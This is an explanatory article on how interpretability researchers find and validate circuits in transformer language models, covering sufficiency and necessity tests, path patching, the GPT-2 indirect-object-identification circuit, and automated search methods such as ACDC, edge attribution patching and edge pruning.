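# Validating neural-network circuits found by experts or by automated search: tests of necessity and sufficiency

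## What a circuit is and what the two tests ask

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks produce their outputs. Much of it concerns circuits. A circuit is a small part of a network that researchers believe produces a specific behaviour, such as ending a sentence with the right name. Researchers find candidate circuits by tracing the computation by hand or by running a search algorithm. They then test a candidate by switching off parts of the network and measuring how the behaviour changes. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) note in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that many published circuits fail strict versions of the two standard tests, sufficiency and necessity.

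In December 2025, Smith and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could directly help solve on the way to artificial general intelligence. Lindsey (2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, from the long-term aim of fully understanding a network's mechanisms to work likely to help AI safety immediately or within six to 18 months.

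### The model as a graph

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how well it would fit next. Nearly all current language models are transformers. In a transformer, each token position starts out as a list of numbers, its embedding, and a stack of layers then adds to that list. A layer contains several attention heads, which copy information from one token position to another, and an MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron), which transforms the information at a single position. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the update for position *i* at layer *l* as

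$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

where *h* is the running list of numbers, *a* is what the attention heads contribute and *f* is what the MLP block contributes.

The running list is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far, with no processing of its own. Every layer reads from it and adds to it. The output of a head in layer 2 is therefore still part of the sum when a head in layer 9 reads the stream, so any component can affect any later one without the layers in between passing its output along. In practice, many of these links carry little information. The stream has hundreds or thousands of dimensions and a single head typically works with 64 or 128 of them, so two heads can use separate parts of the stream and never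 interact.

Because each component reads a sum of earlier components' outputs, researchers can treat the model as a graph. A node is a component, such as a head or an MLP block, and an edge is the route by which one node's output reaches another. Heads in the same layer count as separate nodes because, as Elhage and colleagues show, an attention layer's output equals the sum of what its heads would produce independently. A researcher can therefore alter one head's term without altering the others. To cut the edge from node A to node B, a researcher changes A's term only in the sum that B reads.

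GPT-2 small, a 2019 model used in much circuit research, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP block, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks. A graph connecting these components from the embedding to the logits has 11,611 edges, counting each head's query, key and value inputs as one. The number of possible subgraphs is vastly larger.

A circuit is one of these subgraphs, proposed as the part that produces a stated behaviour. The rest of the model is its complement. A small example, which Rai and colleagues take from Elhage and colleagues, has two heads. In a text that contains "Mr Dursley was thin and bold" and later breaks off at "Mr D", the first head records, at the position of the fragment "urs", that "D" came before it. The second head, at the end of the text, finds that record and raises the score of "urs" as the next token. The two heads and the connection between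 them form an induction circuit, which continues sequences that have occurred before.

The earliest work on circuits treated nodes as features, which are human-interpretable properties of the input such as "is an animal". Most later work uses whole components as nodes, sometimes at a specific token position. The choice of node affects what a circuit claim means, because a head in the circuit may also perform unrelated functions that a component-level graph cannot separate.

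### A task with a right and a wrong answer

The standard example in this literature is indirect object identification, or IOI. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as this one:

*When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to*

The next word should be "Mary", because John is giving the drink to the other person. The task suits circuit work because a short rule solves it (find the names, drop the one that occurs twice, output the other) and because researchers can produce test sentences in bulk. Wang and colleagues generated theirs from 15 templates, filling in names, places and objects at random.

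The sentence above is a clean prompt, one that elicits the behaviour. A corrupted prompt is a minimally changed version that does not:

*When Mary and John went to the store, Anna gave a drink to*

No name occurs twice now, and there is no reason to prefer Mary to John. The two prompts are otherwise identical, so any difference in the model's internal state must come from the changed name. Wang and colleagues replaced all three names with unrelated ones, which also removes the information about who Mary and John are. Inputs other than ordinary text can be corrupted in different ways. For a model trained on protein sequences, *Retrieval and competition* (2026) used the same sequence twice, hiding the first position in the clean version and an internal position in the corrupted one.

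To measure the behaviour, researchers usually take the logit difference, which is the score of the correct token minus the score of a chosen wrong one. In an invented example, the model gives "Mary" 16.0 and "John" 12.5 on the clean prompt, a logit difference of 3.5. Logits are on a logarithmic scale, so this makes "Mary" about 33 times as probable as "John" (*e* to the power 3.5). On the corrupted prompt the scores are 14.2 and 14.1, a difference of 0.1, so the two names are almost equally probable. The first difference is realistic: across 100,000 sentences, Wang and colleagues measured an average of 3.56, and the right name scored higher than the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

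The average probability of the right name in the same sentences was only 49%, since a drink can also go to "the" barman or "a" friend. The logit difference leaves out such alternatives because it compares only the two names. However, a component that raises the logits of both names equally, perhaps because it detects that a name should come next, leaves the difference unchanged. A circuit found with this measure is therefore a circuit for picking Mary over John, and may omit the components that lead the model to predict a person at all.

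### Removing the complement, removing the circuit

Ablation means replacing a component's output so that it no longer carries information about the task. The replacement may be zero, an average over many prompts, or the component's output on another prompt, and the choice can greatly affect the results. In patching, which uses the third option, the researcher runs the model on one prompt, saves a component's output, and inserts it into a run on another prompt.

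This can be done in two directions. Noising puts a corrupted output into a clean run. If noising a certain head lowers the logit difference from 3.5 to 2.0, the clean run was relying on that head. Denoising puts a clean output into a corrupted run, and denoising the same head might raise the difference only from 0.1 to 0.9. The two effects can differ because restoring one head does little when the behaviour also needs a second head whose input is still corrupted. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe noising as a test of a component's necessity and denoising as a test of its sufficiency.

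For a whole circuit, the two tests differ in which side of the graph the researcher removes.

- **Sufficiency:** ablate the complement and keep the circuit. The circuit is sufficient if it still reproduces the behaviour on its own.
- **Necessity:** ablate the circuit and keep the complement. The circuit is necessary if the behaviour disappears.

With the invented scores above, a good IOI circuit would give a logit difference near 3.5 in the first test and near 0.1 in the second. In the sufficiency test, the circuit's nodes normally have to recompute their outputs from whatever input still reaches them. If the researcher instead replaced the outputs of the last heads before the logits with saved clean ones, the model might well produce the right name even if the rest of the proposed circuit were wrong.

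*Retrieval and competition* applies the first test to a protein model. The model ran with every component set to zero except a chosen subset, which was first attention components from two layers, then those components plus MLP blocks, and then the full proposed circuit. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models represent the difference between living and non-living things, applies the second test. An algorithm had ranked the edges of four models by importance, and ablating only the top 20 edges pushed faithfulness (how closely the output matches the full model's) below 0.1 in all four. The circuits that could reproduce the behaviour alone were often far larger, so a small set of edges may be necessary without being close to sufficient. The necessity measure in that study is called "comprehensiveness".

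Neither result implies the other. The full model is trivially sufficient for everything it does, so a sufficiency score means little without the size of the circuit. Necessity alone is also weak evidence that a component is specific to a task. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small could still do the IOI task after they knocked out any single MLP block except the first. But a block so early may do groundwork that almost any task requires, so knocking it out could harm IOI along with much else, even if the model chooses between Mary and John elsewhere.

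Test results also depend on which components the researchers chose to remove. The IOI circuit has 26 attention heads, and when testing the circuit, Wang and colleagues ablated only heads and left every MLP block running. Their sufficiency result therefore applies to the 26 heads together with all the model's MLP blocks. When the researchers knocked out every MLP block after the first layer, the model could no longer perform the task. The circuit may still be right about which heads matter, but it is not a self-contained part of the network that can find indirect objects with everything else switched off.

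### Locating a circuit and explaining it

Both tests concern location, meaning whether a given set of nodes and edges carries the behaviour. A circuit could pass both without anyone knowing what any of its heads do. Explaining the circuit requires further claims about the role of each part, which need their own evidence.

Wang and colleagues first used patching to find heads that strongly affected the output, then ran separate experiments on what those heads were doing. One group, which they called Name Mover Heads, seemed to attend to the correct name and copy it to the output. Ablation alone could not have established this, because removing a head that promotes "Mary" could lower the logit difference by the same amount as removing one that suppresses "John".

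So they tested copying directly. They took the model's internal representation of a name, passed it through the weights that determine what a head writes, and checked whether the same name was among the five highest-scoring tokens. It was more than 95% of the time for all three Name Mover Heads, and less than 20% of the time for an average head. This is good evidence for copying, but it does not come from either of the two circuit tests.

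There is less evidence for other roles in the same circuit. Wang and colleagues proposed that a group of Duplicate Token Heads detects that "John" has already occurred. They confirmed that these heads look back at earlier copies of a token, even in random text, but did not have time for further checks on how the heads detect a match and what they then write. The missing checks weaken the case for the label, but not the case for including these heads in the circuit, which rests on patching. Conversely, a plausible account of what each head does is not evidence that the list of heads is complete.

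The distinction matters more because expert-guided and automated searches produce different things. In expert-guided work, a researcher usually starts from the output, finds the components that affect it, forms a view of what they do, and moves back to whatever feeds into them. The process is slow and hard to scale, as Bayat Makou and colleagues observe, but it produces an explanation along with the subgraph. Automated methods score or prune the edges of the full graph and return a sparse subgraph, which researchers then usually test for sufficiency. These methods don't include interpreting the parts, so they can return a circuit that reproduces the behaviour very well without any explanation of how it does so.

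Automated search still needs human judgement at the start, too. *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) is a software library with thirteen search algorithms, eleven of which require matched clean and corrupted prompts. Somebody has to write those pairs, or at least a rule for generating them, and Seth and colleagues regard this as the practical bottleneck that has kept circuit discovery largely confined to a few standard tasks. This helps explain why so much of the literature still uses the indirect-object identification task, with its prompts about Mary and John going to the store.

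## Finding a candidate by hand: tracing back from the output

Wang and colleagues found the circuit for indirect object identification by starting at the logits and working back towards the input. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this study as the standard for tracing a circuit by hand.

The output is a convenient place to start because the final residual stream is the sum of every component's contribution. Testing each term therefore covers everything that could affect the logits directly.

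### Path patching

Ordinary patching does not show how a head affects the output. Suppose noising a head in layer 8 lowers the logit difference. That head may write the name itself, or a head in layer 9 may use the first head's output to find the name. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to distinguish these possibilities. It changes one head's output only along its direct routes to a chosen receiver, which can be the final residual stream or an input to another head.

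Researchers number heads by layer and then by position in the layer, counting from zero, so 8.6 is head 6 in layer 8. Measuring its direct effect on head 9.9 takes four steps:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and on the corrupted prompt, saving every head's output both times.
2. Run the clean prompt again, but give 8.6 its corrupted output and hold every other head at its saved clean output, so that no other head can react to the change. Save the input that 9.9 would now receive.
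3. Run the clean prompt a last time, changing only the input to 9.9, which takes the value saved in step 2. Everything after 9.9 recomputes as usual.
4. Compare the logit difference with that of the unaltered model.

A large fall means the model was relying on this link. Wang and colleagues averaged each measurement over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

Step 2 recomputes the MLP blocks, so a route from head 8.6 to head 9.9 through an MLP block still counts as direct. Only routes through other heads are excluded. The method can therefore link two heads correctly without showing that an MLP block between them transformed the information.

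Wang and colleagues tested one sending head at a time. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the technique to claims about any set of paths from input to output. Their example is a network with two layers, *f*₀ and *f*₁, each of which adds its output to the stream:

$$G(x) = f_1(f_0(x) + x) + f_0(x) + x$$

The input *x* occurs four times in the formula, once for each path through the network. Each occurrence can have its own label:

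$$G(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1(f_0(x_3) + x_2) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

To test the claim that *f*₁ does not use *f*₀'s output, a researcher sets *x*₃ to the corrupted prompt and the other three inputs to the clean one. If the claim is true, the output stays the same. A list of important nodes could not express this claim, because both layers may matter even if the connection between them does not.

### From the logits back to the repeated name

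The example sentence about Mary and John ends with "gave a drink to", and the model predicts the next word at that final "to". Wang and colleagues measured the direct effect of each of the 144 heads on the logits at that position, using corrupted sentences with three unrelated names. Most heads had little effect. Noising 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 caused a large drop in the logit difference, which suggested that these heads were writing the right name. Noising 10.7 or 11.10 caused a large increase, so those two heads were making the right name less likely.

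The next question was why the three helpful heads, the Name Mover Heads, attended more to Mary than to John. A head compares a query from its current position with a key from each position so far. The better the match, the more attention it gives that position, and the more of that position's value it copies. Earlier heads can affect the queries, keys and values. Wang and colleagues traced only the queries. The values seemed to be simply copies of the names, and the key at "Mary" comes so early in the sentence that it probably holds little information about which name will be repeated.

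Path patching to the queries of the Name Mover Heads identified heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. When the researchers noised all four links at once, the Name Mover Heads attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The four heads were evidently reducing the Name Mover Heads' attention to the subject of the sentence, so the researchers called them S-Inhibition Heads.

These heads attend mostly to the second "John", and their values were the input that mattered most. Four earlier heads affected those values. Two, 0.1 and 3.0, attend from the second "John" back to the first. The other two, 5.5 and 6.9, attend from the second "John" to "went", the word after the first "John", as induction heads do. An induction head needs an earlier head to record which word came before, so Wang and colleagues ran path patching to the induction heads' keys at "went" and found heads 2.2 and 4.11.

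A check on the S-Inhibition Heads' keys added 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, whose attention patterns are less clear. Eight more heads emerged only when the researchers knocked out the Name Mover Heads and repeated the search. The full list is:

| Class | Heads | Working at | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | find the first "John" |
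| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | find the word after the first "John" |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | steer attention away from "John" |
| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" | lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | "to" | take over when the Name Mover Heads are gone |

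The circuit has 26 heads, 18% of the model's total, in seven classes. Each head belongs to the circuit at only one token position, so the circuit contains only 1.1% of all head-position pairs. With the model's other heads ablated, the circuit gave 87% of the full model's logit difference.

### Testing the roles

*The Same But Different* (2024), a comparison of models trained in different languages, points out that path patching alone only identifies important heads. Assigning the roles in the table required other evidence.

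The simplest evidence is which words a head attends to. At the final "to", the Name Mover Heads gave "Mary" an average attention of 0.59 out of 1. The more attention they gave a name, the more strongly they wrote it to the output, with a correlation above 0.81 over 500 samples. This could still reflect something particular to these sentences, so Wang and colleagues also ran the copying test described earlier, which all three heads passed.

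The same test explained the two heads that work against the right answer. When the sign of their output was reversed, they reproduced the name 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head. They seem to be copying heads that subtract the name instead of adding it. Wang and colleagues speculated that this keeps the model from being too confident when it is wrong. *Copy Suppression* (2023) proposes more specifically that both heads lower the score of a word that the model is already predicting and that occurs earlier in the text. A test for this behaviour in the larger GPT-2 medium identified two of the three heads that most opposed the right answer on the same task.

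Wang and colleagues tested the earlier heads on sequences of 100 random tokens, with each sequence repeated once. This text has no names or grammar, so it tests whether a head behaves the same way outside the task. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended more to the previous token than any other heads in the model. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the top five for induction, and 0.1 and 3.0 were among the top three for finding duplicates. Head 0.10 did not stand out. In ordinary text it mostly attended to the current token, but it looked back to an earlier copy if the token was a repeated name, so the label "duplicate-token head" fits it in a much narrower range of cases.

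The S-Inhibition Heads required the most elaborate test. They might be passing on which name to avoid ("John") or which position to avoid (that of the first "John"). Normally the two go together. The researchers separated them by taking the four heads' outputs from altered sentences and patching them into the original run. A sentence with different names in the same order gives the right position and an unrelated name. Swapping "Mary" and "John" in the opening clause gives the right name and the wrong position. Combining such changes produced six cases, with these logit differences:

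| Name passed on | Right position | Wrong position |
|---|---|---|
| Right name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Wrong name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple sum fits the results well:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$$

Here *p* is 1 for the right position and −1 for the wrong one, and *t* is 1, 0 or −1 for the right, unrelated or wrong name. Position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name. The formula's average error is 7% of the original logit difference. When both position and name are wrong, the logit difference favors "John" almost as strongly as it originally favored "Mary".

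The researchers also used this result to check the previous step of the trace. If the duplicate-token and induction heads supply the position, patching them with altered positions should do nearly as much damage as patching the S-Inhibition Heads. It did at least 88% as much, while changing the names and keeping the positions did less than 8% as much. Attention patterns alone could not have shown this, since a head that attends to the first "John" might be passing on the name rather than the position.

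### Decisions and missing checks

Other researchers now treat the 26 heads as the correct answer when they test search algorithms. Seth and colleagues, for example, compare their algorithms' output with the published head classes. But the list depends partly on choices that Wang and colleagues could have made differently. An earlier workshop version of their paper counted 28 heads in seven classes. The eight backup heads are those that belonged to no other class and passed an effect threshold of 2%, which the researchers say they chose arbitrarily. Only four of the eight closely resemble Name Mover Heads, and one writes against the name it attends to. An algorithm that misses a few backup heads is therefore not necessarily wrong.

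Wang and colleagues' largest decision was to look only at attention heads. They reasoned that the task requires moving information between positions, which only heads can do. But MLP blocks can transform the information once it arrives. When the MLP blocks after the first layer were removed, the average logit difference was −1.1, meaning the wrong name had the higher logit on average. They left the MLP blocks' role to future work.

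They also list checks they skipped for lack of time. Besides those on the duplicate-token heads, they did not analyse the induction heads' weights to confirm how these heads match and copy tokens, or investigate how they come to supply a position. Induction heads normally raise the score of the word that followed the current word's earlier occurrence, which here would be "went", so this circuit uses a known mechanism in a new way. They also did not explain why the S-Inhibition Heads look at the second "John".

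The choice of prompts also matters, because all the measurements are averages over randomly generated sentences, and averages can hide exceptions. The post *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI* reports running GPT-2 small on all 9 million sentences that one family of the original templates can produce. The model failed for a noticeable share of the names, including Lisa. A circuit traced from average effects describes what the model does on typical sentences and does not show for which names the model does something else.

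### Other circuits found by hand

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, used the same backward search on a different task. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 32. To make corrupted prompts, they changed the last two digits of the starting year to 01, so almost any ending would be valid. Because the task has many right answers, they measured the total probability of valid years minus the total probability of invalid years, rather than a logit difference.

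The researchers included the 12 MLP blocks as candidates alongside the 144 heads. MLP blocks 8 to 11 and head 9.1 had the strongest direct effects on the logits. An MLP block cannot read from earlier positions, so the researchers traced back through these blocks and found a few heads, in layers 5 to 9, that carry the starting year forward. To see what each part contributed, they converted its output directly into scores for possible years. The heads raised the score of the starting year, blocks 9 and 10 raised the scores of the years after it, and block 11 raised the scores of roughly the next 50 years.

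Block 8 showed no such pattern but still mattered, mainly because it prepares information for the blocks that do the comparison. In path patching, noising its direct route to the logits lowered performance by 14%, while noising its routes through later blocks lowered it by 39%.

Hanna and colleagues also found that the input to these blocks arranges the years in numerical order. When they removed the dimensions that hold this arrangement, performance barely changed, even though comparing years would seem to require it. So a model doesn't necessarily depend on a pattern that makes sense to a researcher.

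A third hand-found circuit completes Python docstrings, the comments that describe a function and its arguments, in a four-layer model with no MLP blocks. The model must predict the next argument name. Researchers corrupted the correct name, the names before it in the function's definition, and the names already listed in the docstring, one at a time, and followed each piece of information through the model. Two heads in the last layer copy the argument name to the output, much as the Name Mover Heads copy "Mary". Another head, 1.4, attends to the preceding tokens at one position and acts as an induction head at another, so a single label for it would be wrong.

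All three studies used small models and sentences generated from templates, which let the researchers change one fact and keep everything else the same. In each circuit, attention heads move a piece of information to the position where the model makes its prediction. These similarities may reflect the choice of tasks as much as how language models work. Researchers choose tasks with a clear rule because they are easier to trace, and less orderly behaviours may not have circuits that a person could trace this way.

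### Strengths and costs

Tracing by hand produces explanations that lead to further predictions. Since the IOI circuit works by detecting the repeated name, it should make more errors when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" to the prompts, and the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the increase. They acknowledge that someone could have found this weakness without the circuit. The result is still evidence for the proposed mechanism that a list of important heads could not have provided.

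Studying individual heads closely also reveals unexpected behavior. Wang and colleagues found heads that push the model away from the right answer and heads that start copying names only after other heads are removed, though they had no reason to expect either.

The labels are less reliable than the measurements behind them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a head in Pythia-160M, another small language model, that earlier researchers had labelled a previous-token head. In 150 samples of ordinary text, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. It may still act as a previous-token head on the original task, but its role is less general than the label implies.

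Haklay and colleagues also tested whether experts had grouped heads sensibly, reasoning that swapping the weights of two heads that do the same job should hardly change the model's output. They scored groupings from −1 to 1, where higher values mean that heads resemble others in their own group more than those outside it. The expert classes for the IOI circuit scored 0.21, while random groups averaged −0.28. For the four other circuits tested, the expert classes scored between 0.02 and 0.17, again well above random groups. The classes therefore reflect real similarities between heads, but they are far from sharply separated.

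The main drawback of tracing by hand is the time it takes. According to Haklay and colleagues, such analyses have typically required a substantial amount of time from several people. The work is still slow with newer tools. In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, estimated that understanding the circuits its tracing method produced took a few hours per prompt, even for prompts of only tens of words.

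Experts save effort by testing only some of the possible components and routes. Each search in the IOI study covered at most 144 heads, so the researchers never had to measure most of the model's 11,611 edges. But they would miss any component that acts through a route they did not follow. For example, if Hanna and colleagues had considered only attention heads when tracing the greater-than circuit, they would have found the heads that carry the starting year but missed the MLP blocks that compare it with the possible endings.

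## Finding a candidate by automated search

A researcher tracing a circuit by hand has to decide at every step which heads and routes to examine next, while an algorithm can examine every edge in the graph. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) divided circuit research into three steps and automated the last: choosing a behaviour, a set of prompts and a metric; choosing the units that will serve as nodes; and patching repeatedly until only the important connections remain. Later algorithms do the last step faster by estimating the effect of each patch from gradients or by training a mask over the whole graph, but people still do the first two.

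### ACDC: testing one edge at a time

Conmy and colleagues called their algorithm ACDC, for Automatic Circuit Discovery. It judges a subgraph by how closely its predictions match the full model's, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_v P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

Here *P*(*v*) is the probability the full model gives token *v*, and *Q*(*v*) is the probability the subgraph gives it. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree on every token. If the full model were certain of "Mary" and the subgraph gave "Mary" and "John" 50% each, the divergence would be log 2, or about 0.69.

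The search works backwards, as Wang and colleagues did:

1. Run the corrupted prompts through the model and save every component's output.
2. Start with the full graph. Visit the output node first, then each earlier node in turn.
3. For each edge into the current node, send the corrupted value along that edge and measure the KL divergence again.
4. If the divergence rises by less than a threshold τ, delete the edge for good, which leaves the corrupted value in place. Otherwise restore it.

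Suppose τ is 0.01 and the current subgraph has a divergence of 0.050. Cutting one edge raises the divergence to 0.053, so ACDC deletes the edge. Cutting the next edge would raise it from 0.053 to 0.081, so ACDC keeps that edge.

ACDC tests each edge with the previously removed edges still missing, so the result depends on the order of the tests. In one experiment, Conmy and colleagues found that changing the order changed the outcome. The threshold limits the damage from each deletion but not the total. In this example, a thousand deletions that each add 0.005 to the divergence would all pass, but together they would raise it by 5. The user has to measure the finished circuit's faithfulness separately.

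On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges, and the earlier manual analysis had identified all 68. (The graph has 11,611 edges if each head's query, key and value inputs are counted together.) On IOI, ACDC missed the Negative Name Mover Heads when the metric was the logit difference. These heads lower the correct name's score, so cutting them off improves the metric and the search removes them. With KL divergence, which penalizes any departure from the full model's output, ACDC recovered them only at very small thresholds.

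### Attribution: estimating every edge at once

ACDC is slow because every test requires another run of the model. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced the tests with an estimate. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), gives each edge the score

$$\text{score}(e)=(e_{\text{corrupted}}-e_{\text{clean}})\cdot\frac{\partial M}{\partial e}$$

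where *e* is the value that the edge carries and *M* is the metric. The gradient ∂*M*/∂*e* is the rate at which the metric changes when *e* changes slightly, starting from the clean run. Multiplying it by the full difference between the corrupted and clean values assumes that the rate stays the same all the way. One backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients when a model is trained, produces the gradients for all edges together. EAP therefore needs only two forward passes and one backward pass for each pair of prompts, however many edges the model has. The user then keeps the *k* edges with the largest scores, ignoring the sign.

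The estimate can fail when, for example, the metric is min(*a*, 1), which rises with the activation *a* until *a* reaches 1 and then stays flat. In this example, the clean value of *a* is 3 and the corrupted value is 0.

- **Actual patching:** the metric falls from min(3, 1) = 1 to min(0, 1) = 0, so the true effect is −1.
- **EAP:** at *a* = 3 the metric is flat and the gradient is 0. The score is (0 − 3) × 0 = 0, and the edge looks irrelevant.
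- **Averaged gradients:** at *a* = 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 the gradients are 1, 0 and 0, with an average of 1/3. The score is (0 − 3) × 1/3 = −1, which is correct.

EAP can also overestimate an effect. If 0 were the clean value and 3 the corrupted one, the gradient would be 1 and EAP would predict a rise of 3, although the metric would rise by only 1. Syed and colleagues found that EAP's scores in the docstring model were on average about twice the measured effects and correlated fairly weakly with them (*R*² = 0.27). Running ACDC on the smaller graph EAP had selected gave better results than EAP alone, so the estimate can be useful as a first filter even where individual scores are inaccurate.

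Flat gradients also prevent EAP from using KL divergence as its metric. The divergence is at its minimum of zero in the unpatched model, so every gradient, and therefore every score, is zero.

#### Integrated gradients

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, introduced the averaged version as EAP-IG, where IG stands for integrated gradients. For an edge from node *u* to node *v*, the score is

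$$(z'_u-z_u)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial L\left(z'+\frac{k}{m}(z-z')\right)}{\partial z_v}$$

where *z* and *z′* are the clean and corrupted input embeddings, *z*ᵤ and *z′*ᵤ are the outputs of node *u* on those inputs, and *L* is the metric with its sign reversed. The method blends the two prompts at the input and runs the model on each blend. One set of *m* runs therefore serves every edge. Blending each node's output separately would take longer in deeper models, and Hanna and colleagues found that it gave similar results.

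They recommend *m* = 5. In the example above, with *a* changing in proportion to the blend, the formula samples the gradient at 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. Only the first gradient is 1, so the estimated effect on the metric is −0.6. This estimate is still wrong, but the edge no longer disappears from the ranking. The three midpoints gave the exact answer because exactly one third of the path lies below 1.

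The difference was largest when GPT-2 small had to choose a verb that agreed with its subject, as in "The keys on the cabinet *are*". EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful at every size below 1,000 edges. Many of the heads it selected had no incoming edge in the circuit, so they received only corrupted input and dropped out, which left the circuit empty at 100 and 200 edges. EAP-IG avoided this partly because it gave a high score to the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP block. Its averaging of gradients reduces the error of the estimate but does not remove it. On IOI, with logit difference as the metric, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while a circuit built from measured patching effects quickly passed 0.8.

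#### Replacing the gradient

Relevance patching (*RelP*; Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps EAP's formula but replaces the second factor, the gradient, with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation. This technique passes a model's output score backwards and divides it among the components that contributed to it. Each type of layer has its own rule, and most of the rules treat part of the calculation as a constant. In an attention head, for instance, the attention weights stay fixed.

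The rule for activation functions, the nonlinear steps inside MLP blocks, shows why this helps. GPT-2 uses GELU, which multiplies its input *x* by a factor Φ(*x*) between 0 and 1. At *x* = −0.75 the output is about −0.17, but the gradient is almost zero because the curve is at its lowest point. RelP holds Φ(*x*) constant at 0.23 and uses it as the coefficient, so 0.23 × −0.75 recovers the output of about −0.17. The same approach works in the min(*a*, 1) example. At *a* = 3 the function multiplies its input by 1/3, so the predicted effect of changing *a* from 3 to 0 is 1/3 × −3 = −1, which is correct. The prediction is exact only because the corrupted value is 0. If it were 2, patching would have no effect, but the rule would predict −1/3.

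Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the estimates with actual patching on 100 IOI prompts. For the outputs of MLP blocks in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the measured effects was 0.006 for plain attribution and 0.956 for RelP. RelP needs the same three passes as EAP, but someone has to choose suitable rules for every type of layer.

Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) present a related method that avoids gradients in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*. It splits each activation into a part that comes from a chosen source and a remainder, and carries both through the model with fixed equations. The method can treat a head at each token position as a separate node, as Wang and colleagues did by hand, and it takes seconds where ACDC often takes hours. It also involves a choice, because its equations count any product of the two parts in an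 attention head towards the remainder.

### Learned masks: choosing edges together

Attribution scores each edge as if all the others were intact. But most edges are removed from the final circuit, and an edge that matters in the full model may be useless once its neighbours are removed. Mask learning deals with this by adjusting all the edges at once.

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, give every edge a number *z* between 0 and 1. The input to node *i* is then a sum of blends:

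$$\text{input}_i=\sum_j\left[z_{ji}\,y_j+(1-z_{ji})\,\tilde{y}_j\right]$$

where *y*ⱼ is node *j*'s current output and *ỹ*ⱼ is its output on the corrupted prompt. At *z* = 1 the edge is intact and at *z* = 0 it is fully corrupted. An edge with a current value of 3, a corrupted value of 0 and a *z* of 0.8 would carry 2.4. The model's own weights stay fixed while training adjusts the *z* values to keep the KL divergence low and push the share of deleted edges towards a target. At the end, the method rounds every *z* to 0 or 1, and the edges at 1 form the circuit.

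Conmy and colleagues earlier adapted subnetwork probing, which trains a similar mask over nodes and was originally designed to find the part of a model that holds some linguistic information. They changed the training objective to KL divergence and replaced deleted nodes with corrupted activations instead of zeros.

Training a mask gives the search so much freedom that it may find a subgraph that produces the right output in a way the full model does not. Conmy and colleagues checked for this by running their searches on networks whose trained weights they had reset. Subnetwork probing could still reduce the divergence somewhat, especially when it replaced nodes with zeros, which suggests that it can find circuits that don't exist. A mask can also fit the particular prompts used in training, so Bhaskar and colleagues tested their circuits on separate prompts. Earlier studies had often used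 the same prompts for finding and testing.

Edge Pruning has worked on a much larger model, CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.88 million edges. The task was to evaluate logical expressions such as "(not False) and False". A circuit of 1,041 edges evaluated 79.25% of them correctly, compared with 82% for the full model. When the prompt included worked examples, a circuit of 1,464 edges scored 87.25%, compared with 89.25% for the full model. The search needed 32 high-end graphics processors because the method stores every earlier component's output separately so that each node can receive its own blend.

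*Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) reduced memory use by masking nodes instead of edges. One training run learns masks for whole attention and MLP blocks, for individual heads and for neurons, the individual units inside a block. If the mask for a block is 0, everything inside it is removed too. The method used between a third and an eleventh of the memory of earlier methods, and could search the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on a single processor.

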